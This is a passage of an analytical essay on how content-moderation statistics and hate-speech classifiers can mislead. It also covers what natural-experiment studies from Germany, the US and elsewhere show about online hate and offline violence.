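The number of posts a platform removes depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. Meta (2022) reported that Facebook had acted on 21.7 million pieces of violence and incitement content in the first quarter of that year, up from 12.4 million in the previous quarter. It attributed the 75% rise to better and wider automatic detection. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a fall in that quarter to adjustments the company made to improve the accuracy of its detection. Neither change is evidence that users had become more or less violent.

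The same applies to the drop after January 2025. Automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after it, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). Meta had chosen to remove less, so the drop can't show that there was less harmful content.

Meta estimates prevalence separately. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) describes how the company samples the content people viewed and has reviewers check it for violations. A post with a million views counts far more than one with ten, and a post the platform deletes before anyone sees it doesn't count at all. This is a sensible measure of what users are exposed to, but it doesn't count how many people write such posts.

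Reported prevalence can also change only because the way it is measured has changed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to new training for the reviewers who label the samples. In the same report, Meta said it would start using AI to measure prevalence. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, argues that the rule changes of January 2025 changed what counts as a violation, so stable figures afterwards may not mean that behaviour stayed the same.

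### How totals produce false trends

Many researchers and monitoring groups want to know whether dangerous speech is rising, but a monthly count of flagged posts can barely change even when dangerous speech rises sharply. Suppose the number of dangerous posts in the worked example doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 per million. The classifier then flags 1,400 dangerous posts and 19,960 harmless ones, and the total number of flagged posts rises by only 3%.

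Now suppose the number of dangerous posts stays at 1,000, but a football tournament prompts many posts about slaughtering the other team, which raises the false positive rate from 2% to 2.5%. The total number of flagged posts rises by 24%. A researcher who plotted these totals would report this as a rise in dangerous speech, and would miss the real rise in the earlier example.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) shows the same two errors with Perspective's toxicity labels. Seemingly small mistakes in the labels hid one real relationship in the data and created a false one. Yet in *Evaluation in Online Safety*, a review for the British regulator Ofcom, most of the studies that used hate speech classifiers did not check the classifiers' accuracy.

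When people replace a slur with a new code word, dangerous speech can seem to decline even as it spreads, because the detector's recall drops and it correctly flags fewer posts. Deleted posts can create a false rise. Someone who collects two years of posts today gets only those that survived, and moderators have had longer to delete the older ones. The tweets in HateDay are less affected because the original collectors saved each one about ten minutes after it appeared.

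The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, studied almost 8 million Facebook comments to 100 members of the US House of Representatives. It used OpenAI models to count threats of violence, and found 1,800 in the six months before Meta's change and 7,600 in the six months after. But the number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had begun recommending more political content. Threats per comment therefore rose about 1.7-fold, much less than the fourfold increase that headlines reported.

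Even that increase could have happened without people writing threats more often. If Meta had been deleting 40% of threats before the change and none afterwards, the visible rate would have risen by the same amount. The cause may make little difference to the politicians who read the comments, but it matters to anyone using the figures as a sign of public hostility.

CCDH says its classification was about 79% accurate. That can't apply to all the comments, because a 21% error rate would produce far more errors than the roughly 100,000 comments it counted as abusive. The figure probably comes from a selected sample, and it doesn't show whether the error rate was the same before and after the change. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Both findings could be correct, because Meta's figure covers what all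 its users viewed.

In *Tick tock traitor*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak (2026) searched several platforms for the names of 26 American officials near violent words, took a random 5% of the results, and used OpenAI models to find violent rhetoric against the officials. This rhetoric increased by 241% between the year beginning October 2021 and the year ending September 2025. They compared this with posts on unrelated subjects such as puppies and pizza, which increased by 6%, so the platforms' general growth explains little of the rise.

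However, the number of posts matching the search increased by 179%, so the share that the models classified as violent grew by only about a fifth. Some of the additional matches may have been violent rhetoric, but they would also have brought in more false alarms.

The researchers checked 700 posts by hand and found two false positives and two false negatives, with an F1 of 0.80. These figures imply that the detector correctly flagged only eight posts. Precision in the check was therefore 80%, but eight correct out of ten flagged posts is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The check also doesn't show whether precision changed over the four years.

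### Correcting for known error rates

A researcher who knows a classifier's error rates can work backwards from the share of posts it flags:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the worked example, the classifier flags 2.068% of posts, so the correction gives (0.02068 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true share. But if the researcher believes the false positive rate is 1.9% instead of 2%, the estimate rises to 0.25%, and at 2.1% it falls below zero, which is impossible. The correction is useful when a label is common, but when it is rare, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong.

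Counting the posts that score above a threshold gives a more reliable estimate of prevalence when the threshold is stricter, because false alarms are then a smaller part of the total. Another approach uses the scores themselves. In *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020), people label a small subset of posts, and a statistical model uses these labels to estimate how likely a post with any given score is to break a rule. Applying the model to the scores of all posts gives an estimate of prevalence with an upper bound. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) also models the scores and true labels together, and describes simply counting the posts above a threshold as naive.

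A correction based on old labels can become inaccurate as dangerous posts become more or less common. In the worked example, 3.4% of flags are correct at first, but 6.6% are correct once dangerous posts have doubled. A team that kept multiplying its number of flags by 3.4% would estimate about 720 correct flags when there were 1,400.

Labeling new random samples of both flagged and unflagged posts every month is safer, provided annotators aren't told which month a post comes from. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged posts. If annotators read 2,000 of them and find nothing dangerous, there could still be nearly 1,500 dangerous posts among all 979,320. When dangerous posts are rare, an estimate that includes this uncertainty will often have a range too wide to show whether their number rose or fell.

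### What outside researchers can't see

To check a platform's figures, outside researchers would need a random sample of its posts, including removed ones, and the number of views each post received. They rarely have all of this. Even HateDay, which used a full day of tweets, had no data on views.

Doctor and colleagues could collect only about 75,000 posts a day, so downloading all 16 million search results would have taken more than 200 days. They also lost access to one important forum partway through the study, and they left out Telegram, Truth Social and private messages, where data is harder to get.

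Meta paid for an outside audit of its enforcement figures for late 2021. The auditors concluded, in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), that the figures were fairly stated according to specified criteria. That is useful assurance about the calculations, but somebody from Kenya would have to read the posts Meta's reviewers did not act on to learn whether the reviewers recognise a coded call to violence there.

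## Testing whether online speech raises violence

Researchers can't expose randomly chosen towns to hostile posts to test whether the posts lead to violence. Instead, they look for natural experiments, in which outside events happen to expose some places more than others. In Rwanda, for example, hills blocked a radio signal from reaching some areas. For social media, the most useful natural experiments so far have come from service outages and a law that made platforms delete more posts.

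### How an outage can work as an experiment

Suppose Facebook use is heavy in 1,000 towns and light in another 1,000. These are invented numbers of attacks on refugees per week:

| | Heavy-use towns | Light-use towns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet week | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Week with many angry posts | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Many angry posts, but Facebook is down | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The heavy-use towns have more attacks even in a quiet week, perhaps because they are larger. Attacks rise everywhere in the second week, perhaps because of something in the news. Neither fact is evidence that Facebook raises violence. But the gap between the two groups also grows, from 1 to 4. Comparing gaps, a method economists call difference-in-differences, removes permanent differences between towns and anything that affects all towns equally in a given week.

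The heavy-use towns might still react more strongly to bad news for some other reason, such as watching more sensational television. The outage helps to rule this out because television still works when Facebook is down. If the gap shrinks back to 1 during the outage, Facebook is the more likely explanation.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) applied this design to Germany, where about a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016. According to an earlier draft (Müller and Schwarz, 2019), two charities recorded 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. Two-thirds were damage to refugee homes, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson. Most of the incidents therefore fall outside Benesch's definition of violence, which covers only bodily harm. The link with Facebook, however, was especially strong for arson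 and assault.

Müller and Schwarz measured anti-refugee sentiment by counting the posts about refugees each week on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party. The AfD let anyone post on its page and, unlike other parties, didn't threaten to remove racist comments. The weekly count ranged from 2 to 259 and was the same for the whole country. No annotator or classifier decided which posts were dangerous, so a post defending refugees could count as much as a call to burn down their homes.

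The measure of local exposure was the number of people per head who were active on the AfD page. Müller and Schwarz found a home town for about 34,000 of the page's 93,000 active users, or roughly three per 10,000 inhabitants in the average municipality. In simplified form, their main equation is:

attacks in a town in a week = β × (AfD page users per head × refugee posts that week) + town effect + week effect + controls + error

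If β is above zero, attacks rise more in towns with many AfD page users when the page has many posts about refugees. The controls allow the change in attacks to also vary with other traits of a town, such as its number of immigrants or AfD voters.

A later paper, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024), summarises the published result. A town with one standard deviation more AfD page users per head was 10% more likely, relative to the average, to have an anti-refugee incident in a given week. There were 3,335 incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks, so the average municipality had about a 0.7% chance of an incident each week. A 10% increase therefore means one extra incident in about 1,500 weeks, or 29 years.

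Newspapers had reported a much larger figure from an earlier draft. The New Republic's *A new study links Facebook use to racial violence* repeated the claim that attacks rose by about 50% wherever Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. The 50% figure is about Facebook use in general and the 10% figure is about users of the AfD page, so the difference isn't necessarily a correction.

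### What the outages add

Müller and Schwarz used two kinds of outage to test the link between refugee posts and attacks. Facebook had major failures across Germany in nine of the 111 weeks studied, and individual towns lost their internet connection at various times. They report in the draft that the link disappeared where people were cut off, in both kinds of outage.

Müller and Schwarz changed their claims about internet outages between versions of *Fanning the Flames of Hate*. In an early abstract, they wrote that the effect "decreases with internet outages". By 2019, they wrote that outages "fully undo" the correlation. In the published abstract, they say only that they used the timing of outages to establish causality, without giving the size of the effect.

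The more cautious wording is wise, because the draft's summary statistics imply that only about 300 of its 496,000 combinations of town and week had an internet outage. At the average rate of attacks, those 300 would include about two attacks, so one or two more could have changed the result considerably. The Facebook failures affected every town and so involve many more attacks, but they occurred in only nine weeks, which may have been unusual in other ways.

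Müller and Schwarz address several other explanations, including that a town's number of AfD page users simply reflects local hostility to refugees. To test this, they repeated the analysis with users of the German page for Nutella, a chocolate spread popular across regions and classes. Towns with more Nutella fans also had more attacks when the AfD page was full of refugee posts, except during outages. This is good evidence that Facebook use matters, not only support for the AfD.

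Outages did not reduce attacks except through their effect on social media use, which counts against another possible explanation, that would-be attackers were busy repairing their internet connection. An outage also cuts off news sites and other platforms, but Müller and Schwarz reply that outages made no difference to attacks in areas with high general internet use once they accounted for social media use.

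They also found that the AfD page's posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The link between its posts about refugees and attacks was weaker during the European football championship, the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, when people were paying attention to other news. This fits their theory, although potential attackers may also have been busy watching football during the championship.

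Reverse causation is less of a problem here than in a study of a single town, because an attack in one small town may provoke local posts but will hardly change the national count. The main remaining assumption is that nothing else made towns with many Facebook users react more strongly in the same weeks and stopped doing so during outages. That is plausible but hard to verify with so few outages.

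Founta and Specia urge great care in interpreting such results and cite Müller and Schwarz's study as an example. Müller and Schwarz argue that social media spreads hostility that already has other causes, and write that they do not claim it causes attacks "out of thin air".

### A law that made platforms delete more

An outage cuts people off from everything on a platform, including harmless posts and appeals for calm. Jiménez Durán and colleagues studied a German law, the NetzDG, that specifically targeted hateful posts. It allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to remove hateful content within 24 hours of a user's report. The law took effect in October 2017, and fines became possible the following January.

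The number of people using the affected platforms rose by about 8% relative to other websites and countries. If the law reduced attacks, it therefore probably did not do so by driving people off social media. This makes the NetzDG a more direct test than an outage of whether online speech raises violence.

The researchers first checked whether posts became less hateful. They collected 811,332 tweets containing the German word for "refugee" and scored them for toxicity with Google's Perspective program. They compared the quarter of users who had posted the most toxic tweets before the law with everyone else. After the law, the average score of these users fell by 0.073 relative to everyone else's, or 19% of the earlier average. This is about the difference between the scores for "refugee scum must be removed from Germany" (0.92) and "these refugees should get out of Germany" (0.84).

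The 19% is probably too high. Someone who tweeted about refugees twice in 2016, both times in a rage, could land in the most toxic quarter by chance. Their later tweets would probably be calmer with or without a law. Because the researchers chose the group using the whole period before the law, this kind of regression to the mean would appear as a sudden drop just when the law began. It would also be larger with a stricter cut-off, as the drop in fact was:

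| Users counted as highly toxic | Drop in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Top half | 0.080 |
| Top quarter | 0.084 |
| Top tenth | 0.129 |
| Top twentieth | 0.183 |

These figures come from a simpler version of the analysis. A law that mostly affected the worst users would produce the same pattern, so the table is consistent with both explanations.

The second comparison avoids this problem because it selects people for following the AfD, not for their past toxicity. Their tweets became about 5% less toxic relative to other users' tweets. But Perspective's threat score, its closest measure to incitement, did not detectably change among AfD followers. It fell only among the users chosen for their toxicity. Twitter supplied only tweets that had not been deleted, so the figures reflect both deletions and any change in what people wrote.

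### Did the law reduce attacks?

For the offline comparison, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used 10,080 anti-refugee incidents from 2016 to 2019, including 1,693 assaults. They again compared municipalities by the number of AfD Facebook users per head. If the law worked by removing hateful posts, incidents should have fallen more where more people had been seeing such posts.

They did fall more in those towns, and the researchers put the reduction at 1% for each standard deviation in AfD users per head. In a 2022 draft, Schwarz and colleagues described a similar estimate as a fall of 0.8 percentage points.

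Neither description is easy to interpret, because the researchers analysed the inverse hyperbolic sine of the number of attacks, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers and also works for zero. The estimated change in this transformed number is −0.009. For a town with many attacks, this would mean a fall of about 1%. But most towns had no attacks in most quarters, and going from no attacks to one raises the transformed number by 0.88. The transformed number averaged only 0.12 before the law, so a fall of 0.009 is about 7% of the average. This corresponds to roughly one fewer attack in a typical town every 25 years.

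The comparison is valid only if, without the law, attacks would have followed the same trend in towns with many AfD Facebook users as in towns with few. The trends were similar from the start of 2016 until the law. But the law came within weeks of a federal election and after the number of new refugees had dropped.

The researchers reply that if politics or the end of the refugee crisis explained the fall, attacks should also have fallen more in towns with many AfD voters. The estimate for AfD voters was in the opposite direction. Any other cause would have to reduce attacks where the party had Facebook users and increase them where it had voters, which is a strong argument against the simplest alternatives.

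Another concern is that attacks were much more common to begin with in towns with many AfD users. Towns in the top quarter for AfD users averaged 0.33 attacks every three months, compared with 0.04 in the bottom quarter. If attacks had fallen by 10% everywhere, the first group would have lost 0.033 attacks and the second 0.004, and the difference could have looked like an effect of the law. But attacks had peaked in early 2016, so a difference caused by their general decline should have appeared before October 2017, and it didn't. The result also held when the researchers used the logarithm of attacks per head.

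A second method compared Germany with an average of 21 other countries, weighted to match Germany's rate of hate crime before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than this "synthetic Germany". The researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had passed the law, and obtained a p-value of 0.045, or one in 22, the lowest possible with 22 countries. Lithuania supplied 55% of the synthetic Germany, but the result remained when the researchers left it out. Homicides, which the law should not have affected, showed no clear change.

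### Coordination or changed minds?

If the law reduced attacks, it may have done so by making it harder for attackers to find each other. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that the effect was twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators as for those with one. But this is limited evidence that the law hindered coordination, because they could determine the number of perpetrators for only 9% of incidents. Among these, incidents with several perpetrators were also more common before the law, so the same percentage fall in both kinds would have produced a larger drop in the number of group attacks.

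The law doesn't seem to have changed people's opinions of refugees. In a large German survey, the same people answered questions about refugees in 2016 and 2018. Social media users did not become more positive than non-users, even among AfD supporters. The survey had no question about condoning violence, the other half of Benesch's definition, so the law could have affected whether people condoned it without changing these answers.

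The researchers have since described the results with different degrees of confidence. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) says the law disrupted "the channels that turn hatred into violence". *Moderating Without Censuring* (Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán) also describes the evidence as causal but says it is unclear whether similar laws would have the same effect elsewhere. This more cautious position is easier to defend. Schwarz's 2025 CV still listed the NetzDG study as a working paper.

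### Twitter in the United States and VK in Russia

Evidence from other countries makes it less likely that the German results are a local coincidence. In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, Müller and Schwarz (2023) studied anti-Muslim hate crimes in American counties. Counties with more Twitter users differ from others in many ways, so Müller and Schwarz needed a source of variation in Twitter use that was unrelated to hostility towards Muslims.

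Müller and Schwarz found a source of variation in Twitter use in the 2007 South by Southwest festival, where Twitter attracted some of its early users. A county that happened to have more of these users could end up with more people on Twitter years later, as they brought in their friends. If the festival affected later hate crimes only through Twitter use, Müller and Schwarz could use this variation to estimate Twitter's effect on those crimes. Economists call such a source of variation an instrument.

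After the 2016 primaries, hate crimes against Muslims rose more in counties with higher Twitter use. Founta and Specia, citing a 2020 draft, report that the increase was 38% larger in counties with more exposure to social media. The festival's visitors were not a random sample of Americans. But permanent differences between counties could explain the result only if they began to affect hate crimes around the time of Trump's campaign.

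Müller and Schwarz also found that when Trump tweeted about Muslims, more hate crimes followed over the next few days, along with more xenophobic tweets from his followers and more mentions of Muslims on cable news. This finding comes closer to testing the effect of particular posts, but it is harder to tell whether the tweets caused the crimes. They may have led to crimes through the television coverage, or an event in the news may have prompted the tweets, the coverage and the crimes.

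Bursztyn and colleagues studied the social network VK in Russia for a 2019 working paper, *Social Media and Xenophobia*. Jiménez Durán and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that social networks help people coordinate hate crimes. If that is the main mechanism, a platform could increase violence by connecting people who already want to attack someone, without persuading anybody.

### When violence comes first

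Violence also causes hateful posts. *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2018) studied 13 attacks in Western countries by or against Arabs or Muslims, including the Manchester Arena bombing and the Quebec City mosque shooting. The researchers searched for hundreds of terms that appear in hate speech or in replies to it, and collected 107 million tweets and 45 million Reddit messages from a 19-month period.

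For each attack, the researchers used earlier data and the volume of news to predict how often people would have used each term if the attack had not happened. They then compared this prediction with how often people used the term. If they predicted 1,000 messages containing a term and people posted 1,500, they would estimate that the attack increased such messages by 50%. Attacks tended to increase hate speech, especially messages that directly advocated violence.

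Scharwächter and Müller (2020), in *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?*, object that this method was designed for a single controlled intervention, not for repeated attacks that nobody controls. They also point out that the combined results were not tested for statistical significance. (This is Emmanuel Müller, not Karsten Müller of the German study.) Their own test covers 17 Islamist attacks in Western Europe and North America between 2015 and 2017, each of which wounded at least ten people.

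They ignored the size of each reaction and asked only whether peaks in the use of a hashtag followed attacks more often than chance would predict. Suppose a hashtag peaks on one day in 100, independently of attacks. The probability of at least one peak on the day of an attack or in the following seven days is then:

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077

About one of the 17 attacks should therefore be followed soon by a peak just by chance. If eight were, the probability of getting that many by chance would be less than one in 10,000. Real peaks tend to come in clusters, so Scharwächter and Müller developed a version of the test that allows for this.

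In one study, terrorist attacks systematically triggered bursts of the hashtag #stopislam. People may also use a hashtag to condemn it, so peaks in #stopislam don't measure hate alone. Founta and Specia left this study out of their survey because, in their view, it calculates only correlations and does not control for other causes. Still, few other explanations are plausible when bursts of anti-Muslim posts repeatedly follow terrorist attacks that nobody on Twitter could have predicted.

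These findings make a simple correlation between posts and violence hard to interpret. Suppose hostile posts have no effect on hate crime. A country normally has 1,000 hostile posts and 10 hate crimes a week. In the week after a terrorist attack, it has 3,000 posts and 20 hate crimes, because the attack angers both the people who post and the people who assault strangers. A researcher who compared the two weeks would find five more hate crimes for every additional 1,000 posts, even though the posts caused none of them.

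Posts could rise before hate crimes even if both were reactions to the same event, because an angry post takes a minute to write and an arson takes perhaps days to plan. Checking which came first would therefore not show that the posts caused the crimes. The German studies deal with this better because their week effects remove any increase in attacks that is the same everywhere. The week effects do not remove an increase that is larger in towns with many AfD users, which is why the outages are important.

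Olteanu and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which violence increases hate speech, which then contributes to more violence. Their results establish only that violence increases hate speech. If hate speech also contributes to violence, a correlation between posts and attacks would combine both effects, and a platform could not use the strength of the correlation to estimate how many attacks it could prevent by deleting the posts.

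### From an average effect to a single post

Together, these studies make it likely that social media sometimes increases attacks on minorities. But they mainly compare places with more or less exposure to a platform or a law, so they can't show that any particular post caused an attack.

The German outage study didn't need a classifier to identify dangerous posts. Running one on the AfD page now wouldn't change the estimated effect on attacks, whether it flagged 5% of the posts or 50%, so the study can't show that a detector's labels are right. In the NetzDG study, Perspective helped to measure changes on Twitter, but the researchers compared attacks across towns by the number of AfD Facebook users in each. They had no record of which posts each town's residents no longer saw.

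The posts that contributed to violence may not look dangerous. If social media mainly helps attackers to coordinate, the most important message before an attack might be "eight o'clock behind the station". That message contains no hallmark of dangerous speech, and a toxicity program would probably give it a low score.

Researchers cannot use social media's average effect on violence to work out how much any one post contributed. Suppose a region has 110 attacks where it would have had 100 without social media, and a classifier flagged 1,000 posts there. One post might have contributed to all ten additional attacks, or hundreds might have made people slightly more willing to join in. The ten might also have resulted entirely from posts that the classifier did not flag. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that each flagged post had a 1% chance of causing an attack.

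The same applies to changes in a classifier's count. If flagged posts fall by 30% after a new law and attacks fall by 5%, the law may have caused both. But the fall in flagged posts may have made no difference to the attacks, since the law could have reduced them by removing a few private groups where people planned them.

A platform could test its labels more directly by reducing the visibility of flagged posts in a randomly chosen half of a country's municipalities. This would raise fewer ethical problems than deliberately exposing people to incitement, although someone would still have to justify leaving the posts visible in the other half.

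Even a national experiment might be too small. At the rate in the German data, each half of the country would have about 780 anti-refugee incidents a year. If hiding flagged posts in one half prevented 10% of the incidents there, the two halves would differ by about 78. Random variation would often produce a difference of 40 or so, so a year-long experiment would have only about an even chance of a statistically significant result. Posts that spread between the two groups of towns would make the effect harder to detect. If the experiment did show that hiding the flagged posts as a group had prevented attacks, the platform still could not tell which posts had mattered.

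## Forecasting violence from posts

Posts can help forecast violence without causing it. Suppose several residents of a town write that people should stay indoors tomorrow because young men with machetes are gathering near the market. A forecaster should take these posts seriously, but a detector of dangerous speech shouldn't flag them, since they are attempts to keep people safe.

Something can cause violence and still be a poor predictor of when or where it will happen. In the German study of attacks on refugees, a town with many users of the AfD's Facebook page had a weekly risk of just under 0.8%, compared with about 0.7% for an average town. Even if Facebook caused the whole difference, the best forecast for either town in any given week would still be that no attack would happen.

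The studies of outages and moderation laws therefore can't show whether a monitoring group should act when the number of flagged posts rises, which needs to be tested separately.

### What a fair test requires

A group testing whether its count of dangerous posts gives a week's warning of attacks should decide in advance, and write down, which districts and dates it will use and what counts as an attack. Otherwise it could try 20 sets of keywords against five kinds of violence, and about five of the 100 combinations would be statistically significant by chance.

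The group could then fit its model to data from 2023 and 2024 and forecast each week of 2025, using only information available before that week began. Splitting the weeks at random into training and test data would make the test too easy, because the model could use data from the days after a riot to "predict" it.

A warning also has to come early enough to act on. Brown, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization*, mention the man charged with killing 11 people at an American synagogue, who announced his intentions on the social network Gab moments before the attack. His post accurately signaled the attack but left almost no time to respond.

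Finally, the forecast should be better than one based on past violence alone. Attacks often recur in the same places, and they also provoke hostile posts. *Digital Aftershocks* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, examines how American extremists amplify and exploit political violence online after it happens. A count of hostile posts may therefore add little to what forecasters could learn from records of recent attacks.

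A Granger causality test checks whether earlier values of one series improve predictions of another, beyond what the second series' own past can predict. *Triggered* (2026) applies the test to seven years of data from two extremist forums and a mainstream news community, with news coverage as the predictor and behaviour on the forums as the outcome. A test of whether posts predict attacks would be close to what an early-warning system needs, if the researchers scored it on weeks they had not used to fit the model. Despite the test's name, a good result would not prove that the posts caused the attacks.

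### Comparing cities, neighbourhoods and months

Three studies have looked for links between posts and offline events across many places. *Race, Ethnicity and National Origin-based Discrimination in Social Media and Hate Crimes* (Relia, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared American cities. *Hate in the Machine* (Williams, Burnap and colleagues, 2019) studied small areas of London. *Born for a Storm* (Karell, Linke and colleagues, 2023) studied Parler, a social network popular with the American hard right.

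| | US cities | London | Parler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 100 cities | 4,720 areas | US urban areas with their surroundings |
| Period | 2011–2016, all years combined | Eight months in 2013–2014 | January 2020 to January 2021 |
| Posts | Discriminatory tweets | Hateful tweets | Activity of all kinds |
| Outcome | Hate crimes over race, ethnicity or national origin | Racially or religiously aggravated offences | Hard-right unrest |
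| Timing | Same six years | Same month | Unrest in the following month |

Relia and colleagues used a classifier to search 532 million tweets for those involving discrimination. They then separated "targeted" tweets, in which the writer was discriminating, from tweets recounting discrimination the writer had suffered or witnessed. The ratio of targeted tweets to these personal reports was significantly related to hate crimes. When the percentages of both kinds were in the same statistical model, neither was significantly related to hate crimes.

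The published values of this ratio range from 0.02 to 0.91, so it is probably the share of discriminatory tweets that were targeted. If the model uses a logarithmic scale, as the paper's other city models do, a share ten percentage points higher was associated with about 41% more hate crimes. Excluding seven cities with unusually high counts lowers the figure to about 21%.

The researchers controlled for income, population density and the population's make-up by ethnicity, age and sex. They did not list total population among the controls, although they analysed the number of crimes rather than the rate. Large cities have more crimes of every kind, so anything that distinguishes large cities from small ones could appear to predict hate crime. The researchers had also chosen many of the cities based on their hate-crime counts.

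Police practice also affects the counts. Phoenix recorded the most hate crimes, 566, and has a police unit for bias crimes, which most big cities lack. Castleton, Vermont, recorded none but had the 17th highest proportion of discriminatory tweets. Relia and colleagues do not claim to forecast crimes, and their study combined all six years, so a tweet from 2016 could help account for a crime from 2011.

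### Hate tweets in London

The London study is closer to a forecast because it followed the same areas from month to month. Williams and colleagues had data on 6,572 offences and 21.7 million tweets with a location, and their classifier labelled 294,361 of the tweets hateful. Annotators of the training data judged whether each tweet was offensive or antagonistic about race, ethnicity or religion, which is a much broader category than dangerous speech.

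In the stricter analysis, which compares each area only with itself in other months, each additional hateful tweet was associated with about 0.09% more offences. The average area had eight hateful tweets a month and about one offence every six months. Doubling the number of hateful tweets there would correspond to one extra offence in about 64 years.

The paper's illustration of the effect is wrong. It reports that harassment rose by a factor of 1.004 for each hateful tweet, and that 100 more tweets would mean 0.4% more harassment. But a factor of 1.004 means 0.4% more for a single tweet, so 100 tweets would multiply harassment by about 1.5. The 1.004 factor comes from a version of the analysis that also compares different areas. The stricter version gives an increase of about 8% for 100 tweets. It shows no significant link for criminal damage, although the text reports one for every type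 of offence.

Adding hateful tweets to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 5% to 29% for all offences combined. The model without tweets was a weak baseline because it contained only census figures, such as long-term unemployment, which stayed the same throughout the eight months. The previous month's offences would have been a much stronger baseline. Tweets also show where people are, and busy places have more crime. When the researchers added the total number of tweets, the estimated association between hateful tweets and offences fell by nearly half.

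Williams and colleagues write that their models can determine whether online hate comes before offline crime. But they do not describe any lag between the two, so an assault on the 3rd of the month could be paired with tweets from the 20th that were reactions to it. They also do not describe controlling for earlier crime or forecasting months outside the data the model used.

### Parler and unrest in the United States

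Karell and colleagues compared Parler activity in one month with later unrest. They controlled for permanent differences between areas and for anything that affected the whole country in a given month, such as the presidential election. According to the American Sociological Association's *Hard-Right Social Media Activities Lead to Civil Unrest* (2023), 10% more activity predicted 0.04% more unrest events per 100,000 people in the next month.

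At that rate, even a tenfold increase in activity would predict only about 1% more events. An association this weak could be real but of little help in deciding where to send anyone next month. The abstract lists placebo tests and sensitivity analyses, which help establish that the association is real, but it doesn't mention forecasts for months left out of the analysis.

Unrest is also a broader outcome than violence. SSRC's *Online Extremism and Offline Harm*, an essay by Karell, describes an earlier version of the study with nearly 2,000 events, only some of which caused injuries or deaths. A typical one was a fistfight between militia members and counterprotesters in Stone Mountain, Georgia. The team found very little talk of coordination on Parler, and changes in that talk over time didn't match changes in unrest. They propose that Parler made users think such events were more acceptable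 than they had believed. If so, a search for posts that organise violence would have missed most of what linked Parler to the unrest.

Kane (2025), in *The Intensity of Social Media Messages and Right-Wing Collective Action*, uses a large language model to score transcripts of Parler videos, including for hostility to other groups. These scores are closer to a measure of dangerous speech than the amount of activity is, but they would still need to predict unrest better than a simple record of where it had happened before.

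### From a correlation to an early-warning system

Other descriptions of the London study make stronger claims than the paper itself. Williams and colleagues write that causal claims "would stretch the data beyond their limits". Their university announced the results under the headline *Increase in online hate speech leads to more crimes against minorities*, and said the team's online dashboard was meant to "pre-empt outbreaks of hate crime on the streets". A statement for REF 2021, Britain's assessment of university research, says the models showed online hate speech "can predict" hate crime offline. In statistics, "predict" often means only that two things are correlated in data already collected, but a police officer would reasonably take it to mean a forecast.

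Williams and colleagues' model uses tweets to predict crime recorded by the police. As they argue, tweets avoid some of the bias in predictive policing because the police do not produce them, but the crime records can still be biased. If victims in one area rarely report attacks, a model fitted to those records will underestimate the link between hateful tweets and attacks there.

Newer projects also use independent records of events. Amarasinghe, Nanlohy and colleagues (2026) built a violence index from millions of online comments using a list of violence-related words. Its labels agreed with those of large language models on 75% to 81% of 700 comments. They compared the index with official homicide figures and deaths recorded by ACLED, a project that collects data on political violence. The index correlated strongly with ACLED's figures in areas with large populations.

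An index built from online comments could be valuable where official records are poor, because people often discuss killings that the authorities have missed. But comments about last night's shooting help to measure violence that has already happened. To show that the index gives early warning, researchers would need to forecast next month's deaths more accurately from this month's comments than from this month's deaths.

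The Stimson Center's *Social Media Mis-/Disinformation and the Risk of Atrocities in the United States* argues that more systematic data on false narratives online would help show when those narratives lead to violence, and so improve early warning. Location is a particular obstacle because, as Karell points out, researchers usually know where violence occurred but seldom know where people wrote or read a post.

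### Can posts show who will become violent?

Other researchers try to forecast which people will act violently. Brown and colleagues searched news reports, court documents and terrorism databases for right-wing extremists convicted between 2015 and 2021. They found 139 and matched 26 of them to accounts on Gab, the chat service Discord or the neo-Nazi forum Iron March. For comparison, they used 48 extremists without such convictions, whom they found through reports by anti-hate organisations.

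The researchers call the first group "mobilized", but many of its members had not attacked anyone. The group's offences include three murders and seven assaults, along with possessing weapons or terrorist material, making threats and belonging to a banned group. The comparison group may include people who were violent but not caught, or who will become violent later.

One researcher first read 32,785 posts by ten people from each group, without knowing who had been convicted. These are some of the results:

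| Content | Share of posts, convicted | Share of posts, not convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 3.71% | 2.38% |
| Avoiding detection and other practical advice | 1.56% | 1.10% |
| Weapons | 0.77% | 0.06% |
| Threats of violence | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| Inciting others to violence | 0.28% | 0.32% |

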